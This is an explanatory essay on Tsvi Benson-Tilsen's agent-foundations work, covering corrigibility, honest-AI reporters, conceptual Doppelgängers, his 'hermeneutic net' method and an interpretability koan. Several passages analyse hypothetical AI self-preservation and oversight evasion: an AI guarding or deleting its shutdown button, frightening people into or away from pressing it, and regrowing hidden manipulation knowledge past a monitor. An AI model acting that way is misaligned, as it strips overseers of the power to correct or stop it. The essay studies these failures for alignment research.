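# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's hermeneutic net: how to study agency when the concepts are missing

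## Why Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment lacks the concepts it needs

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen is a mathematician who spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, working on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people want. He writes on his own blog and, as TsviBT, on the forum LessWrong. His central claim is that nobody yet has the concepts needed to design an aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. He proposes finding them by questioning all the relevant concepts together, a method he calls a hermeneutic net. He set it out in *A hermeneutic net for agency*, which he finished on 4 September 2023 and later cross-posted to LessWrong. It draws on his earlier post *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem* (2022). In an April 2024 dialogue, *Koan divining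 alien datastructures from RAM activations*, he uses an alien computer to explore how anyone could come to understand a mind.

Benson-Tilsen joined MIRI in June 2017, according to the Foresight Institute's profile *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*. He had already collaborated on "Logical Induction", a paper about assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. He has since left alignment research, and on the funding site Manifund he now gives his field as human intelligence enhancement. Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead* reports that he left because he concluded that neither he nor anyone else is currently smart enough to solve alignment.

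At MIRI he worked on agent foundations, where researchers try to work out what agents, goals and decisions are, mostly through mathematics and philosophy. People often call the field preparadigmatic, meaning that it has no agreed concepts, questions or methods yet. Its researchers therefore rely on pretheoretical concepts, everyday ideas such as "honest" or "wanting" that no theory has yet made precise. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead start with neural networks. They try to explain what a network computes by examining its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the numbers that a particular input produces inside it). The streetlight effect is named after the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In this debate, streetlighting means working where progress is easy to see instead of where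 the answer is likely to be.

### Corrigibility and the utility function

Benson-Tilsen's first example is corrigibility, the property of an AI that accepts and helps with correction by its makers. Most goals give an AI a reason to resist correction, since an AI whose goal is changed will do less to achieve the original one. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an entry on a reference site about alignment, describes a preferable agent, which would think about itself as its programmers think about it. It would see itself as unfinished and perhaps badly designed, welcome outside correction, and check with the programmers before doing anything drastic based on its own calculations.

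Benson-Tilsen finds this compelling but cannot say what it means. The description relies on words like "error", "correct" and "mistaken", and something is an error only relative to what somebody wants. A reader can fill the gap because they know roughly what it is like to suspect that their own judgement is off, including their judgement about how to repair it. An engineer would need an explicit description of that state of mind.

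The obvious technical tool is the utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a score. An agent with a utility function takes the action with the highest expected score. One could try to express self-doubt by making the agent unsure which of several functions U₁, U₂, … is the right one, with probabilities p₁, p₂, …. It then picks the action with the highest expected value of p₁U₁ + p₂U₂ + …. But that sum is itself a utility function, and the agent acts on it without hesitation. If the right function instead depends on something in the programmers' heads, a sufficiently advanced agent has a reason to take the programmers apart, learn everything it can from them, and act on that without hesitation. The Arbital entry's goal is a doubt about the whole formula that does not enter the formula as another term. A reader of the entry asked whether the agent would hold back if it thought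 most outcomes might score terribly, and whether it would then manage anything beyond very small steps.

MIRI's researchers ran into the same trouble in a smaller problem, described in the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (excerpted in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*). U1 scores how well an AI follows instructions, U2 scores how cleanly it shuts down, and pressing a button switches the AI from U1 to U2. An AI running on U1 has a reason to guard the button or delete the code behind it, because a press lowers its U1 score. To remove that reason, one can define V, which equals U1 in worlds where nobody has pressed the button and U2 in worlds where somebody has. An AI that maximises V will leave the code alone and will build the same button into any AI it makes.

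The AI also now cares whether the button is pressed. Suppose it expects 10 points under U1 and 6 under U2. It will then keep people away from the button. If the numbers are reversed, it will scare them into pressing it. Rescaling the two functions so that the AI expects 10 points from each removes the incentive, but only until the first setback. When its forecast under U1 drops to 8, the AI would rather be shut down. MIRI ran workshops on the problem, with an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist among the participants, and nobody found a good answer.

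V secures one part of corrigibility, since the AI preserves the button, but the AI no longer leaves the decision to people. Benson-Tilsen complains that each technical substitute recovers only "a different strict subset" of the properties in the intuitive idea. His diagnosis requires only that nobody has so far stated a compact core of corrigibility. The workshops are modest evidence for any stronger claim. MIRI concedes in its own account that the world has put far less effort into this problem than into string theory, and Arbital leaves open the possibility that such a core exists and somebody could still state it.

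### A plan for an honest AI

The second example is an invented conversation in *A hermeneutic net for agency*. Its speakers, Ḥaḥam and Rasha, have the Hebrew names of the wise and wicked sons in the Passover liturgy, and Rasha asks the hard questions. Ḥaḥam wants to make an aligned AI by making an honest one. The AI will propose plans, and its makers will ask what each would lead to. They will reject a plan unless the AI can confidently say that it has results they like.

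Rasha points out that a filter only removes plans. If nobody has aimed the AI's search at outcomes people like, every plan with large effects will have some bad effects, and an honest AI will say so. The makers will then reject them all and be left with an AI that is aligned "only in the sense that a literal sponge is aligned". Ḥaḥam answers that the makers can also ask an honest AI what it is trying to do, and if the answer is bad, they at least know what to fix.

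Designers can check a report about the effects of an action against what happens, but it is much less clear what would count as an accurate report of what an AI wants. So Rasha asks how Ḥaḥam would make an AI honest in the first place. Ḥaḥam changes the plan and proposes training a second system, a reporter, to learn where the first AI stores various facts and read them off. The idea resembles eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a research problem associated with the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The problem is how to get a model to reveal what it knows, including what its outputs do not show.

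Training the reporter requires known answers. If the AI steers a mouse through a maze, the trainers know where the cheese is and can mark the reporter right or wrong. They cannot do this for facts they cannot check, and those matter most, because a very capable AI will use ideas that no human has had. Ḥaḥam hopes that accurate reporting is a simple enough concept that a reporter trained on checkable facts will also report the others accurately. Rasha says that may be so, but the reporter would then have to follow the first AI's thinking at that AI's level and explain it to people. That takes considerable general intelligence, and getting such a system to pursue any goal, even honest reporting, brings back much of the alignment problem. Ḥaḥam replies that the reporter can be weaker than the AI it watches, since it uses that AI's ideas, and that the AI could hardly hide its thinking.

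Rasha has two answers, one of which concerns translation. Suppose a grandmaster makes a move to weaken a pawn chain, a diagonal line of pawns in which each defends the next, and someone has to explain it to a beginner who knows only about attacking and defending single pieces. They can say that the bishop attacks the pawn on f2, which defends the pawn on e3, which defends the pawn on d4, and so on. By the end, they have either taught the beginner what a pawn chain is or failed to explain the move. Similarly, an honest report on ideas that people lack would have to teach them those ideas, and the reporter's training on cheese doesn't prepare it to do that.

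The other concerns what people do with the reports. Suppose they delete whatever the reporter labels as knowledge of how to manipulate humans. The AI's tasks still reward that knowledge, so further learning will tend to rebuild it in a form that the reporter does not label. Benson-Tilsen calls the result a conceptual Doppelgänger, an idea that serves the same function in a mind as another idea but isn't recognisable as it. *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem* gives everyday examples. Before astronomers knew that the morning star and the evening star were one object, they had two separate ideas of it. An official may have one idea of a policy for press conferences and another for making decisions. An AI could plan around coffee cups by computing paths for objects of a certain shape and density, without containing anything an observer would label "coffee cup".

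One might search for Doppelgängers by looking inside the AI for anything that carries much the same information as the forbidden idea. Benson-Tilsen grants that this search could expose a crude deception, in which the AI keeps a fake set of thoughts for show and a matching real set elsewhere. He expects the search to do worse when the knowledge is partial, when it is spread through other skills, or when the AI rebuilds it only at the moment of use. He offers no experiment, only reasoning about how learning systems would be expected to behave, and how strong the pressure would be in a given system is an empirical question.

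Benson-Tilsen suspects that honesty looked promising because of an intuition that it is comprehensive. When a person speaks honestly, the speaker and the planner are the same, "looking out from behind the same eyes". Whatever drives the plans passes through the point of view that the speech comes from, so honest speech would reveal it. This assumes a unified mind, one that treats a given proposition either as true in everything it does or as false in everything it does. Honesty in such a mind might rule out Doppelgängers altogether. A reporter is a separate system that reads some of another system's contents, so its honesty gives no such assurance. Ḥaḥam gave up comprehensiveness when he turned honesty into a training task, but he kept using the word "honesty". Benson-Tilsen adds that the ELK researchers seem to him perfectly aware that these concepts are problematic, so the dialogue illustrates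 a way of going wrong without attributing the mistake to anyone in particular.

### Keeping, formalising or discarding a vague concept

Ḥaḥam formalised part of his concept, but he could also have kept it as it was or dropped it. Benson-Tilsen thinks each of these three responses falls short.

If researchers leave a concept vague, it can cover everything they hoped for from it, but it gives them little guidance. Ḥaḥam could shift from an honest mind to a fact-reader without noticing because "honesty" fitted both. Some current work takes a similar approach. Max Harms proposes training an AI with corrigibility as its only goal so that no other goal conflicts with it, as Robert Wiblin's interview with him for the 80,000 Hours Podcast explains. The worry on Arbital is that if an AI is trained to have a property nobody can formalise, nobody would know how to test it well enough to rely on it once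 the AI became much more capable. If researchers instead formalise part of the concept, they can calculate with the result, as with V, but the calculation covers only that part.

It is sometimes right to discard a confused idea. Giving up on "make the AI so that it never feels anger" loses little, since that was never a promising route to safety. But Benson-Tilsen argues that other confusions are essential, because any successful approach has to resolve them, whatever vocabulary it uses. His main example is the cluster of ideas around wanting, such as value, intention, goal and motive. The AIs that people hope will be extremely useful are useful because they choose actions for their consequences. Something must determine which consequences they aim at, and a researcher who avoids the word "want" still has to explain what that is.

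He compares this to Greenspun's tenth rule, a programmers' joke that any sufficiently complicated C or Fortran program contains a slow, buggy version of half of Common Lisp, a more expressive language. Programmers who avoid Lisp end up needing its features and building them badly. Similarly, a theory that avoids "wanting" will end up with makeshift replacements for it, conceptual Doppelgängers in the researcher's own thinking. Or the result will be what he calls a shell game, in which the researcher always leaves the awkward question to another part of the proposal and never answers it.

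*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* gives a reason to think this confusion is less pressing. It argues that people need not build AIs with long-term goals that would stay safe under extremely hard optimisation, and that the systems that matter most for now have intermediate capabilities. Such an AI still has aims, so the question of what determines them remains. But a rough answer may be enough if the AI is not searching hard for gaps in it, in which case "essential" is a matter of degree.

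*We are confused about agency*, a February 2026 LessWrong post, disputes this diagnosis, putting about 65 per cent on the view that "confused" misdescribes the state of knowledge. It argues that probability theory, decision theory, economics and learning theory already share powerful concepts, which are very likely enough to explain most of what agency involves. Benson-Tilsen replied in the comments that one could have said the same of biology before Darwin, when naturalists knew a great deal but lacked the idea that organised it. The analogy shows that a field can have a large literature and still lack a key concept, but not that this is true of agency. The post also doubts that a single idea could organise the study of agency as Darwin's organised biology, since limited agents may work in many different ways.

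The two were closer on alignment. The author agreed that the concepts for *aligning* an AI do not exist yet, and said that corrigibility, among other things, remains hard and maybe confusing. But the author would study narrower notions directly, such as trust between an AI and its makers. Benson-Tilsen thinks that a mind able to rewrite itself may discard whatever narrow property researchers have studied, so they need to understand minds well enough to know which parts will last.

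### Whether research can come back to the original aim

Benson-Tilsen gives Ḥaḥam a good reply. Ḥaḥam could say that the idea of honesty is imprecise, but that we can keep this in mind while we work on the questions the idea lets us ask now. He could add that the details will teach us how minds work, so we will return to the large problem better equipped. Benson-Tilsen calls this "well enough and true enough". Rasha objects that Ḥaḥam has stopped keeping track of his original goal, so he cannot tell how little of his work contributes to it.

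This is a persuasive account of how research can fail, but it does not show that partial formalisation must fail. The aim survived in the work on the shutdown button. MIRI's researchers wrote down V, compared the behaviour it would produce with what they had meant by a correctable AI, and rejected it because an AI with V would manipulate its users. They tested their work against the vague concept at every step. *Finding gliders in the game of life*, from ARC, is a milder case. It pursues ELK by searching for the reason behind correlations in a model's output, and tries the idea on gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid of a simple simulated world. This is a long way from honesty, but it still aims to locate what a model represents. The comprehensive honesty that Ḥaḥam began with requires more, and finding one representation of a glider does not establish that there is no second.

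Benson-Tilsen has a deeper reason for distrusting formal models. In *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* he writes that "the agency you can write down is not the true agency". A model made of a utility function, a set of beliefs and a rule for choosing fixes in advance what kinds of parts a mind has. He thinks real minds can change even in the parts one would have called fundamental. If he is right, the loss comes from the formalism itself and would occur even if the researcher never forgot the original aim. This is a conjecture about minds, and it is much harder to establish than the point about Ḥaḥam.

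Even the weaker point has a practical consequence. MIRI's researchers could see that V was wrong because they had a fairly clear idea of what the button was for. Ḥaḥam had only a feeling, never put into words, that honesty covers everything, so he had nothing to check the reporter against. If he had first written down that an honest AI must have no second, hidden way of thinking about the same thing, he could have trained his reporter and still known what it left out.

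## Questioning all the concepts at once: the hermeneutic net

If Ḥaḥam had written down what an honest AI must be like, the description would have included words like "thinking" and "hidden", which are no clearer than "honesty". In *A hermeneutic net for agency*, Benson-Tilsen proposes analysing the related concepts as well. He lists about a hundred words for them, from "agency" and "belief" to "flaw", "time" and "boundary". He calls the method an untested conjecture and just the first obvious thing to try.

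### Three obstacles to revising a concept

Suppose researchers who want a better concept of optimisation believe that a corrigible AI doesn't optimise to deceive its operators. They look for a meaning of "optimise" that makes this true and useful. One candidate is "to control the world so that it ends up in one of a small set of possible states". They then have to ask what "world" means. If the operators check the AI by reading its internals, the AI could trick them by changing how it thinks, so "world" has to include the AI's own thinking. "Deceive" and "operator" need the same treatment, and each answer raises more questions. Benson-Tilsen says that careful analysis ends in gridlock this way. He thinks only a few of the connections between concepts are essential, but a researcher doesn't know at the start which ones.

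A missing concept is also hard to notice, because people stretch their existing concepts to cover the gap. His example is timeless decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky developed at MIRI. In Newcomb's problem, a person may take one or both of two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1,000,000 if a very reliable predictor expected the person to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The usual argument for taking both is that the money is already in place, so taking the transparent box as well always adds $1,000. But if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two exact copies of a person each choose whether to cooperate with the other or betray them. Each copy does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but the copies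 will choose alike, and they do better if both cooperate than if both betray.

In timeless decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning occurs, including in a copy or a prediction. Benson-Tilsen speculates that the theory grew from noticing that supposedly "irrational" choices do better and that the arguments against them are flawed. He says that people more often find puzzles like Newcomb's problem odd and move on, add an exception to their existing theory, or call the problems incoherent. They stop looking once they have an answer that works locally. Many decision theorists still defend taking both boxes, so the example will mainly persuade readers who already think that taking one is right. The new concept also came from a couple of puzzles, without a systematic revision of everything around them.

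The last obstacle is that people ask questions using the concepts they already have. If everyone who studies values starts from the same everyday idea and examines the same aspects of it, they will all miss the same things. Revising one concept at a time may not help, because a better idea of "value" can look worse than the old one until "agent" and "belief" change with it. Benson-Tilsen compares this to a climbing move in which the climber lets go of most or all of the holds and has to catch several new ones at once. He grants that science and mathematics get people out of their old concepts and that step-by-step inquiry may eventually reach everything, but he worries that it will take too long.

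He also says that examples of this problem are hard to pass on, since they make sense only to someone who has done the long inquiry. That makes his claim hard for others to check. Physics offers a partial test. A commenter on *We are confused about agency* compared today's researchers to physicists before Einstein, and advised them to look for the clearest anomalies as clues to a better theory. The post's author replied that Einstein had worked on a specific problem in the existing theory, the fact that the speed of light is the same for observers moving at different constant speeds. Special relativity did change several concepts together, including time, length and simultaneity, as Benson-Tilsen would expect. But Einstein got there from a well-chosen anomaly, which a researcher could take as a reason to look for a better puzzle instead of building a net.

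### How the method works

Benson-Tilsen hopes to limit how far questions spread from one concept to another by doing some work on the neighbouring concepts in advance. A researcher might begin with "action" and move on to "decision" well before fully understanding "action". When the work on "decision" raises a question about actions, the researcher can use the examples and distinctions from the earlier work.

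Work on each concept starts from a promising idea about alignment. The researcher picks a concept in it that could make the idea more precise or show that it is unfounded. To unpack the concept, the researcher collects clear examples, clear non-examples, near misses, and cases where it is unclear whether the question even makes sense. The researcher also writes down the concept's intuitive cores, such as a definition, a central example or a property it ought to have, and looks for cases that fit some of these but not others. Finally, the researcher lists formal concepts that capture part of the idea and asks what people had noticed when they started using the concept.

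The demands on the concept come next. Researchers use the concept in definitions and in statements they believe, and each use limits what it can mean, though some uses conflict. Researchers may also have thoughts that they cannot quite put into words but could express with a better concept.

At this stage the researcher has to ask whether the concept can be dropped and, if not, exactly why not. Benson-Tilsen includes this check because Mateusz Bagiński pointed out that someone who analyses a concept may become biased towards keeping it, and could reshape the concepts around it until it seems indispensable.

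Next, the researcher generates replacement concepts. The method depends on this step, but Benson-Tilsen specifies it least. The instruction is "Make concepts, somehow", followed by some suggestions. One is to describe the same thought repeatedly, using different central examples and avoiding the words used before. Another is to expand a thought that is hard to express into a long, concrete situation and then try to compress it, as the chess beginner does on grasping the pawn chain as a single idea. A useful new concept should get a new word, and the word can come first, as a placeholder for an idea the researcher expects to form.

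Finally, the researcher works out how each change affects the other concepts. They restate the old examples and propositions in the new terms, see which neighbouring concepts no longer fit, and revise those too, sometimes in pairs. They alternate between this detailed work and the large questions about alignment, so that they can check the analysis against the original aim and correct it.

The name comes from hermeneutics, the study of interpretation. In the hermeneutic circle, a reader understands a passage through its context, and that understanding then changes how they see the context. "Net" suggests a structure spread across many concepts that might catch confusions. It also refers to Indra's net, an infinite net in Buddhist and Hindu tradition with a jewel at every knot, each reflecting all the others.

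### Does a thermostat decide?

An example invented for this report can show how a change spreads. It starts from a proposition Benson-Tilsen uses in passing, that "a decision is when an agent selects an action". The promising idea in this example is that an AI would be safer if it left important decisions to people.

A thermostat turns the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C. If selecting means only producing one of several possible outputs depending on the input, and an action is any output that affects the surroundings, the thermostat selects actions. Whether it decides then depends on whether it is an agent, and people disagree about that. In the discussion of *We are confused about agency*, the author called a thermostat a very weak agent or not an agent at all. Another participant said it wasn't an agent because it doesn't set its own goals.

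Suppose the thermostat counts as an agent. Then it makes decisions, and so does the float valve in a toilet cistern, and "decision" no longer picks out anything that people would want to reserve for themselves. A natural fix is to say that deciding requires comparing options by their expected results. The thermostat doesn't predict what the room would be like with the heating off, so by this definition it doesn't decide.

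Now "action" has to change, because it used to mean an output, and a chess player also compares moves that they reject and never output. So the concept splits into options, which a system represents and may never carry out, and outputs, which it produces. A thermostat, for example, produces outputs without representing any options.

The concept of an agent has to change as well. If an agent is whatever selects actions, and selecting now means comparing options, the thermostat is no longer an agent. One could accept that, or define an agent separately as a system that steers towards a target despite disturbances. The thermostat would then be an agent that never decides, and the original proposition would become "a decision is when an agent chooses among options by comparing their expected results."

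The researcher then goes back to the promising idea. Training could give a neural network the habit of making good moves immediately, without comparing anything. Under the repaired concept, this network never decides, so the rule never requires it to consult people, however much is at stake. The comparing happened during training, which reinforced the outputs that scored well. The researcher could revise "decision" again, or could treat the training process and the network together as the agent, which raises the question of where an agent's boundary lies.

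If we drop the word, as Bagiński's check suggests, the rule becomes that an AI must consult people before producing outputs with large effects. This rule applies to the network but not to the thermostat. But an effect is large only compared with what would have happened otherwise, so somebody still has to specify that alternative. This brings back part of the old concept, although people can now make the comparison instead of the AI. Dropping the word achieves more here than repairing it did, but the failed repairs revealed the network case, which any replacement has to handle.

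### Difficulties that Benson-Tilsen concedes

Benson-Tilsen thinks the hardest part is coming up with new concepts that could be useful at all. The usual approach, babble and prune, is to generate many candidate ideas and then discard the bad ones. Without good pruning, he says, the candidates all share the same errors. In the thermostat example, a researcher could produce ten definitions of "decision" that all assume a decision happens at a single moment, and the ten would be little better than one. The method therefore needs good judgement from the start, and people with confused concepts may not have it.

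Another trap is endless doubt about meaning, which Benson-Tilsen calls Wittgenstein's tarpit, after the philosopher. Asking what a word means is part of the method, but researchers can end up asking whether it means anything at all, and a determined critic can reject every answer by objecting to the words in it. Researchers can't end the doubt by finding a foundation. They can explain decisions in terms of agents or agents in terms of decisions, and Benson-Tilsen thinks no direction is more basic everywhere. They have to stop when the concepts are good enough for the purpose, and he gives no rule for recognising that point.

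Minds are also especially hard to study because the role of one part may make sense only within the whole, which nobody understands yet. An advanced AI may also change itself, and even its familiar parts could take on a different role if it has ideas that are new to people.

The difficulty Benson-Tilsen discusses most is that people project their own minds onto others without noticing. Someone who tries to imagine being a bat might close their eyes and picture a cloud of points in space, one for each returning echo. This assumes that the bat thinks in three dimensions. The assumption is probably right, but they may not realise they made it, because they used their own sense of space to do the imagining. If they then had to reprogram a bat for a four-dimensional world, they would hardly know what to change.

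Benson-Tilsen sees the same mistake in the argument that language models lack only feedback from the world to become generally intelligent. He thinks people who say this imagine themselves without feedback, then with it, and assume the model would improve in the same way. Models trained with feedback have become much more capable since he wrote this in 2023. That counts against his confidence that they lacked the necessary machinery, but the argument he criticizes could still be poor even if its conclusion turns out to be right.

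### Objections to the method

A commenter on the post, apparently the independent researcher Roman Leventov, objects that the list of concepts is too wide. The commenter would take concepts like "probability", "cause" and "information" as given, because they already belong to established sciences, and keep the philosophical work for unsettled ones such as intelligence, agency and value. Researchers would define the unsettled concepts in terms of the settled ones, then build AI agents that embody each theory and watch how they behave, first in simulated worlds like those of the games Minecraft and The Sims, and later in restricted real settings.

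Such tests would catch some errors. In a good enough simulation, an agent that maximised V would keep people away from the shutdown button, and researchers could see that something was wrong without any new concepts. A simulation would reveal less about an AI with ideas its designers had never had, which is the case Benson-Tilsen cares about most.

The commenter admits that the established theories may not be final, and that philosophical questioning might expose a flaw that matters for alignment, but thinks this too unlikely to be worth the effort. Benson-Tilsen did not answer in the thread, but a paper he co-wrote earlier is relevant. Standard probability theory gives every provable mathematical statement a probability of 1, so it cannot describe a reasoner who has not found the proof yet. "Logical Induction" addresses this problem. So at least one settled concept did need revising for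 the study of minds, but the paper revised it with mathematics, starting from a clearly stated defect, which is closer to the commenter's programme than to the net.

The comment refers to an essay by the same person, *For alignment we should simultaneously use multiple theories*, which shows the main disagreement. The essay argues that no single mathematical theory can capture human values, but that all the existing theories are very unlikely to share a blind spot. It recommends concentrating on no more than five to seven of them and using them together. How well this works depends on how much their gaps overlap. If three theories each miss 10 per cent of what matters, together they miss only 0.1 per cent when the gaps are independent, but still 10 per cent when the gaps are identical. Benson-Tilsen has a reason to expect a large overlap, since the people who built the theories started from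 much the same everyday idea of values, but neither side measures it.

In a 2025 LessWrong discussion, a participant raised a more basic challenge, asking what would be left for a method like this after setting aside experiments on current models, formal proofs and settled philosophy. The participant suggested that if settled philosophy had the answers, alignment would already have been solved by the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers in the 1920s and 1930s who wanted to base philosophy on logic and observation. The participant also asked what would hold the remaining ideas together and what would stop them from referring only to one another.

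Earlier in the discussion, Benson-Tilsen had called the solution in his post "barely anything", a few guesses at parts of a method, and said that the main point was the problem. He thought that presenting it as a solution may have been a mistake in the writing. He still claimed that people's rough concepts, intuitions and propositions already contain guidance that nobody has used, and that bringing them together would yield a lot of progress. He answered the question itself only with "From scratch but not from scratch" and a link to another comment.

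The net post offers more of an answer than that. The method uses formal concepts, and Benson-Tilsen explicitly says that science and mathematics work. The method also gives researchers grounds to reject proposals, such as a meaning of "decision" that makes a cistern valve a decision-maker or makes an important true statement false. Still, several sets of concepts could pass these checks, as both versions of "agent" did in the thermostat example, and checking for consistency doesn't show which set would help researchers build a safe AI. The post's only remedy for this is to keep returning to the larger aim.

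The LessWrong post *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* describes a related risk, though it criticises the field in general and doesn't discuss the net. It compares some alignment theory to the work of the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who built symbols and equations on top of metaphors, and asks researchers to state their assumptions, ideally as axioms. A commenter replied that much of the field doesn't fit this description, and gave ELK and logical induction among the counterexamples. The description fits the net better than it fits those two. Users of the net would write their assumptions down, but they could not treat them as axioms, because every assumption would remain open to revision.

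### An attempt on the concept of values

Only Benson-Tilsen himself appears to have published an attempt to carry out any part of the net. He has said that three essays from November 2025, all about values, continue the net post. The second, *Ah Motiva 2*, which he published as tsvibt (2025), begins with the aim that a mind's values should let people specify the direction of its ultimate effects. He treats the present idea of values as a promise that revising it will lead to concepts that serve this aim. He declines to define values precisely at the start, because a precise definition would cover only a small patch of the net and stop the idea from developing.

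He then examines the claim that values are "diasystemic", his word for something that many parts of a mind make up together, rather than a separate part. A friendship, for example, consists partly of noticing the friend in the street sooner than one would notice an acquaintance, and partly of skills that work better when the friend is there. If someone lost everything they knew about the friend, a feeling of warmth might remain, but it could soon fade. Similarly, a person has to know what blueberries are to like them, and they learn this by seeing and handling them. So their hands, or something else in the same role, help to make up the value.

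Benson-Tilsen gives parliamentary government as an example of a value that is close to diasystemic but doesn't qualify. Someone who values it wants a certain procedure to settle public questions, including questions that nobody has thought of yet. The procedure touches many subjects, but only as a table touches the things resting on it. He therefore calls this value "transsystemic", meaning that it points from within a mind's present ideas to what lies beyond them. He adds that such a value has to extend to new ways of thinking or other values will replace it, just as a parliament that could not understand a powerful new technology would lose control to whoever could.

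This is recognisably the method of the net post, and the near miss did produce a new distinction. He is most confident of a modest claim, that human values are at present diasystemic. If so, an engineer trying to change one value in a humanlike mind could not expect to find a single component to edit. He allows that a more cleanly designed mind might keep its values separate.

Benson-Tilsen also returns to corrigibility, suggesting that a corrigible mind would regard both its plan and its judgement that the plan is good as products of a possibly failed attempt to build a delegate. This is more specific than "I am flawed" because it identifies what might be flawed. But he doesn't explain how the mind should weigh that doubt when it has to act, which is where the utility function caused problems. The essay covers only one concept and a few related ones, such as reference and interpretation,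 so it cannot show whether analysing a hundred concepts together would be faster than ordinary research.

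## The alien computer and the limits of reading a model's internals

In his dialogue about the alien computer, Benson-Tilsen argues that looking inside a trained network is a poor way to get new concepts. It might seem faster than questioning a hundred concepts together, since an AI may already contain ideas that people lack. He calls the dialogue a koan, after the puzzles Zen teachers set their students. Red, one of the two speakers, begins by saying that neuroscience is a poor source of the missing concepts. Blue can't see why, since brain recordings look like the most direct data on minds that anyone has.

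Red answers that someone who studied soccer in enough detail would eventually need quantum mechanics, but there are faster ways to learn it. A calculator is a closer comparison. A physicist could simulate its circuits and predict every digit on its display while hardly thinking about addition. They would learn the concept from the calculator only if they asked the right questions about it.

### A hash table seen from the memory

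Red then imagines an investigator who can read a computer's working memory (RAM) but can't use the screen or keyboard. The computer is running a program that uses a hash table, and the investigator has never heard of hash tables.

A hash table lets a program find a stored item without searching through all the others. The program uses a fixed calculation, the hash function, to turn the item's name into a number that determines where in memory the item goes. To find the item again, the program repeats the calculation and looks in that location.

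A toy hash table might have eight slots, numbered 0 to 7. The hash function adds up the alphabet positions of the letters in a name, divides by 8 and keeps the remainder. Ann gives 1 + 14 + 14 = 29, so she goes in slot 5. Bob gives 19 and goes in slot 3, and Eve gives 32 and goes in slot 0. Dan also gives 19, so he collides with Bob, and the program puts him in the next free slot, 4. A later search for Dan starts at slot 3, finds Bob there and moves on to slot 4.

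Some programs also use a seed, a number that changes each time the program starts and alters the hash function. Suppose the toy function multiplies the first letter's number by the seed. The slots above are for a seed of 1. With a seed of 3, Ann and Bob both get slot 7, so Bob moves round to slot 0, while Eve goes to slot 2 and Dan to slot 3. All four names are now in different slots than before. Different names would produce different collisions, and on another run the whole table may be in another part of memory. The investigator sees only capacitors switching between charged and uncharged, and doesn't know that there are names or slots to look for.

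An expert might still recognise the table from its collisions, or from the program moving everything to a larger table, but the expert already has the concept. A commenter objected that hashing is an unusually hard case, because designers make hash functions difficult to reverse. Benson-Tilsen replied that he could have used an algorithm with no such component. That is fair, but the example is persuasive largely because of seeds and collisions, which are peculiar to hashing, so it doesn't show how garbled other concepts would look in a program's low-level operations.

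### Building a computer instead of watching one

Blue has to advise a friend, Green, who faces this machine. The advice must speed Green up without explaining hash tables, and it must also help Blue, who has found an alien computer running an algorithm that no human knows.

Blue suggests looking for correlations in the memory, or simulating known algorithms and comparing the results. Red objects that Green would then discard any new idea that didn't soon improve predictions of the memory, even though the right idea may take a long time to do so. Green could also combine familiar ideas, ask other people, or practise on easier mysteries. Red accepts these suggestions but wants something more specific to the problem.

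He hints that in the year 3000, people will call the alien algorithm "J-trees", although nobody will ever have deciphered the alien computer. Blue first proposes to fly kites until then. But the hint implies that people will invent J-trees independently, presumably because they work with computers and run into the problem that J-trees solve. So Green should go away and program a computer to be very useful to a large enterprise, such as a business or a scientific project.

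Suppose this work requires Green to run a slow calculation on a million records, many of them duplicates. Green can save time by storing each result, but must then check every new record against the stored ones. With 100,000 stored results, each new record could take 100,000 comparisons. Green now wants a way to go straight to where a record's result would be stored, which is most of the idea of a hash table. Red thinks setting Green this exact task would be close to cheating, because it gives away so much of the answer. Telling Green to "do hard things" gives away too little, and asking for useful computers falls in between.

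The advice relies on people who face the same problems arriving at the same ideas, and Red assumes this only "to some extent". Green might instead sort the stored records and search them by repeatedly halving the range. That takes about 17 comparisons per record, which may be fast enough that Green never thinks of hashing.

Blue also finds an exception. Green could run an automated search, such as the gradient descent that trains neural networks, and obtain a program that does the job with a hash table inside it. Green would then have a useful computer and still not know what a hash table is. Red concedes this and says he was assuming Green would also want to understand the result. The exception matters a great deal for AI because the nearest equivalent of building a useful computer is building a useful mind, and AI developers are attempting that by automated search.

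### Three morals

Benson-Tilsen's first moral is that data should come from the level at which a thing is organised. An operating system shares memory, processor time and devices among programs. A complete record of the computer's memory and processor leaves nothing out, but it is a bad place to learn what the operating system does. The code that manages the sharing is a far better one. Similarly, any difference in someone's thoughts involves a difference in their neurons, but he would study minds through the distinctions they make for their own use. He adds that the ban on the screen and keyboard was artificial, and that anyone who can use the machine normally should.

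He also argues that people can understand something without access to it. A child who learns addition at school also learns much of what happens inside a calculator they have never opened. Scientists who have had little or no contact can share detailed concepts because they have studied the same subject.

The last lesson is that being able to predict a system is not enough to understand it. A network could learn to predict the next state of the memory without teaching its owner anything about hash tables. Someone who understood hash tables could build one without the recordings, adapt the idea to another purpose, or explain it in a few paragraphs.

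### Experimenting on one's own thinking

To understand minds, Red recommends thinking as well as possible, watching oneself do it, changing how one thinks, and working out principles from what the changes reveal. He compares this to a car, whose parts are easier to understand after someone has replaced them with similar ones. The changes are important because much of the human mind hardly varies, and people find it hard to notice what something does if it is always there. Blue asks whether this is just introspection. Red says "Yeah, sort of", with people as their own model organism, studied the way geneticists study fruit flies.

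His example is the old philosophical claim that space is necessarily infinite. This is unfounded as physics, because space might close up on itself, so that someone looking far enough ahead would see their own back. But people who picture such a space tend to place it inside a larger, infinite one. Red therefore treats the claim as data about how people think. Perhaps people form their idea of space by extending the room around their bodies without limit, much as they form the idea of all the numbers by extending counting. One could then ask where else the mind does this.

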